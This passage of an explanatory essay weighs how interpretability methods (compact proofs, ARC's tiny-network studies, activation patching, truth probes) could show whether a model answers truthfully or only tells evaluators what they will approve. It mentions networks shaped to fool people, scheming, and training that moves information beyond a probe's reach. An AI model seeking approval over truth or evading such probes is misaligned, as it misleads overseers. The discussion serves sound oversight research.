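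A look-up table and real addition fit the training answers equally well, just as the approval rule and the truth rule do on exam questions. The internal evidence shows whether the network is using a look-up table or adding. It is also a reason to expect the network to succeed on the unseen pairs, because the trigonometric identity holds for every pair of numbers.

That prediction depends on people knowing what addition is. If a physicist learned how a model had reached its conclusion about black holes, she would still have to judge whether the method was sound. This may be much easier than judging the conclusion, since she would need to assess the method only once and it can produce thousands of answers. But she could be wrong about the method, as physicists were about the aether.

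### From an explanation to a proof

Removing parts of a network and watching what happens is still an experiment on examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) went further, using their understanding of small transformers to prove how accurate the networks are. They trained 151 transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 adjustable parameters and works in two steps. It pays more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attended to.

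There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by trying them all, but that proof is long. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The network must be right about any other input if it is right about all the simpler inputs that can be built from the same numbers, with the same largest and last numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and allow for the error this causes.

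| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

With four numbers, the shorter proofs only save time. With forty, there would be about 10^72 possible inputs, too many to test, but the second proof would take only about a hundred times as much computation as it does with four. Its guarantee might be weaker than 95 percent, but it would cover inputs that nobody could test.

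The guarantees weaken because of the parts of the model that nobody understands. Suppose a hundred unexplained components each push the output up or down by 1. If they are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that they don't all push the same way. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices separately. Each simplification caused a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

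A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Finding the largest number in a list has such a definition. So does deciding whether any setting of 300 switches works, even though nobody can check a "no" in every case. For problems like these, understanding a network could in principle replace checking its answers. The black hole question has no formal definition of correctness for a proof to use.

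### How far prediction from the inside has come

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the example of the diamond in the vault, tries to predict a network's accuracy from its parameters alone. It aims for an estimate at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks to practise on. The best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

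A network with 10 parameters is enough for a list of two numbers. ARC's researchers deduced from its parameters that it fails on about one in 13,000 inputs. This took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers, but they don't fully understand one with 432 parameters that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They found neurons in it that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one recent number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the remaining neurons are densely connected, and the researchers' approximations become less accurate as they include more neurons. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks on 31 August 2026, Hilton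 (2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

Gross and colleagues succeeded with 8,300 parameters while ARC failed with 432, but Gross and colleagues accepted guarantees well below the true accuracy, whereas ARC wants an estimate as close to it as sampling would give. The 432-parameter network also applies the same step ten times in a row, which gives errors more chance to build up.

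ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for simple networks with random weights, the largest of which had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 330,000 weights. The method calculates the approximate statistical distribution of the neurons' values in each layer from that in the layer before, whereas sampling runs many inputs through the network. It beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outcomes, where sampling is weakest and developers most want assurance. However, the 432-parameter network is hard to understand because of what it learned, and random networks contain no learned algorithms.

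Researchers can often find the parts of a language model that matter for a task, but they can prove little about them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three well-known mechanisms, including the one for recalling facts, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each mechanism was concentrated in one or two attention heads in models whose heads share some of their machinery, but spread over tens to hundreds in models whose heads are separate. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified how closely an interpretable stand-in matches a language model's own computation, but only one layer at a time, because verification tools cannot yet handle the whole model. The model they examined most closely was GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

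The intended meaning of "mechanistic" helps explain why researchers persist with this approach. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher giving his own views admits that the group has no full definition, but says it usually means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. A method that followed this rule would deduce the network's behaviour from its weights, and so avoid the problem of induction for the network itself. Researchers would still have to learn from samples what questions people ask. He thinks relying on samples is acceptable there because training has shaped the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has shaped nature to do so.

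He also says that ARC's plan lacks a mathematical function for scoring how good an output is, and that the group has spent very little time on this. For a physics model, that function would have to contain the truth about black holes or some procedure for finding it. Developers with complete knowledge of the network would know exactly what it computes, but they would still need to know what it should compute.

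### Ruling out one rival

The aflatoxin researchers could concentrate on the steps where rats and mice differ, without tracing the whole chain in people. A developer worried that a network follows the approval rule can likewise concentrate on how that rule differs from the truth rule. A network that follows the approval rule (the "human simulator") has to compute what markers would accept, and its answers have to depend on the result. A network that follows the truth rule (the "direct translator") may also represent what markers believe, since it was trained on a great deal of human writing, but its answers shouldn't depend on it.

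Researchers can look for this dependence with a technique called *activation patching*. Suppose they have found where a network represents the marker's opinion of a physics problem. They take an exam question that the network answers correctly and overwrite that representation with one that stands for a mistaken opinion, leaving everything else unchanged. The network's answer should change to the mistaken one if it follows the approval rule and stay the same if it follows the truth rule.

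Unlike the mark on the exam question, the result of the intervention can tell the two rules apart. Say that the answer stays the same with probability 0.9 under the truth rule and 0.1 under the approval rule. If the developer starts at 70 to 30, an unchanged answer makes the odds

(70 ÷ 30) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 21,

or about 95 percent for the truth rule. The developer gets this from an ordinary exam question, without waiting for an experiment to settle an open one.

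The calculation assumes that the edit hit its target. If there is a 30 percent chance that it missed, and so had no effect under either rule, the ratio drops from 0.9 ÷ 0.1 to 0.93 ÷ 0.37 and the developer's confidence to about 85 percent. An edit that missed can't change the answer, so a changed answer would lower the probability of the truth rule to about 21 percent whether or not the developer allows for misses. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims about networks, lists two that matter here. One is that the parts researchers edit account for every route by which the information could reach the answer. The other is that the edit doesn't do too much by activating a dormant circuit that plays no role in normal use.

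Developers can also repeat the intervention on the black hole question. They can alter the model's representation of what physicists believe and see whether its answer changes, even though they don't know the right answer. This applies comparative process tracing to the step where the two kinds of problem are most likely to differ.

The method can fail because there may be no separate representation of the facts to find. For much of physics, a network may use a single representation for both what is true and what people believe, because it learned everything from what people wrote. It represents the two differently only when it has worked out something that people have not, and people may be unable to tell when that has happened.

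Ruling out the approval rule would not show that the forty pages are correct, since an honest model can be mistaken, but it would make other evidence more valuable. Carlsmith thinks that if developers can rule out scheming, they can learn a great deal from behaviour about how AIs will generalize, even without much insight into their workings. On that view, developers need knowledge of the internals only to exclude the few rival explanations that would make good behaviour in tests misleading, and they can learn much of the rest from ordinary tests.

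### One network, thousands of explanations

An argument of this kind needs the right explanation of the network, and more than one may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search the possible explanations by computer, and they found 85 different circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

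They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm would. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. In a larger set of experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations of the first type from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to anywhere near one.

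Selecting for simplicity still leaves many incompatible circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so simplicity cannot decide between them. Under the tests that researchers now use, the choice of explanation is logically underdetermined. Stricter tests may remove some of this underdetermination. The method of Gross and colleagues provides one, because an explanation that is more faithful to the network tends to give a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

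For the question of hard problems, though, it often doesn't matter that several explanations survive. If they all imply that the network's answer doesn't depend on what markers believe, the developer need not choose among them. The choice matters when the explanations differ on that point, or on what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

Studies of real language models disagree about how often this happens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make in this kind of analysis and found that the alternative circuits were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and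 less common when it is high. If that holds generally, explanations will be least certain on hard problems, where confidence should be lowest.

### Explanations that stop fitting

An explanation of a model simplifies it, and the simplification may hold only for familiar inputs. Dan Friedman and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which the representations vary most. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less closely on new types of input. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, though in others it did better than the original.

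Ladner and Althoff's experiments suggest that rewording a request can change what researchers read from a model's internal workings. Researchers often replace part of a language model with a stand-in that has features people can label, and read the labels. In one example, the labels for a request to cultivate a pathogen were about pathogens, and a safety auditor would have refused it. After a slight paraphrase, the labels were about workplace culture. In tests on GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym preserved only about eight or nine of the 20 most active features in the worst layer (an overlap score of 0.27). When another model rephrased the sentence, about two remained (a score of 0.05). Stand-ins for newer models were mostly more stable, but still lost many features. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since the underlying model changed its next-word prediction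 in 21 percent of the single-synonym cases.

This limit is practical, and developers can watch for it without knowing the correct answers. They can run the original network and its simplified version on the same hard problems and count how often the two disagree. Disagreement proves that the explanation no longer fits the network, whichever answer is right about the physics. Ladner and Althoff also retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 to withstand changes of wording, which lowered the proven upper limit on its error by about 90 percent.

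### Who checks the probe

A more direct idea is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a network's internal activations whether a statement is true. Researchers can then apply the probe to statements whose truth nobody knows, including the conclusion about black holes.

To train or test a probe, researchers need statements they can label. For almost all of these, what is true is also what informed people believe, so a probe that detects informed opinion would get the same score as one that detects truth. Validating the probe therefore runs into the same circularity as validating the model. Probes can also fail in simpler ways. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, 2023) found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed to generalize to statements containing "not".

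Common misconceptions provide a limited test of whether a probe detects truth or only what people believe. Many people believe that bats are blind, but biologists know they are not, so a probe that marks the statement false is not detecting popular opinion, though it may still be detecting what biologists think. To rule out expert opinion too, researchers would need questions that experts got wrong when the network was trained and that later evidence has settled, and there are few of these.

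But developers can also test the probe without any new facts about physics. They can train some networks to give true answers and others to give whatever a simulated, fallible marker would accept, using problems whose answers they know but the marker does not. They then see whether an internal test can tell the two sets of networks apart on only the problems the marker gets right, where both sets behave alike. The developers can check the result because they know how they trained each network. The weakness of this method is that a network deliberately trained to seek approval may do so by a different mechanism from one that came to it by accident.

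Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable. Steel warns that acting on a system may change the causal relations that the action relied on. In his example, an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year, which at first made both landowners and labourers better off. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their neighbours, and poorer villagers lost wages, feasts and bonuses. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until a truth probe classifies its answers as true, the model may become more truthful, or the training may move the relevant information to a place the probe doesn't read. A developer can avoid this risk by using the probe only for measurement and not for training.

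### Could a mechanism be unreadable?

The most serious limit comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with a feasible amount of computation can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a neural network, which is also a program, in this way, its weights would still contain the answer to whether it follows the truth rule, but no feasible analysis could extract it. The network would then be untestable from the inside in the computational sense, even for a developer who has the weights.

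ARC's researcher concedes that standard analysis would be hopeless in this worst case. The group hopes to avoid the problem by monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. He admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this. In practice, though, nobody scrambles networks on purpose. Nothing required the arithmetic network to be comprehensible, yet it turned out to use trigonometry. How readable larger networks are after ordinary training is an empirical question, and the 432-parameter network is a reason not to be optimistic.

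All this work assumes that the mechanism researchers identify on checkable problems also produces the answers to hard ones, and that their tools are still accurate on the hard ones. Researchers can test part of the first assumption on the hard problems themselves, by checking whether the same components are active and whether interventions have the same effects. They can test the tools on networks built to follow a known rule, and on questions that experiments later settle. For a question that nobody ever settles, they have to assume that the tools remain accurate when the network's reasoning goes beyond what people know.
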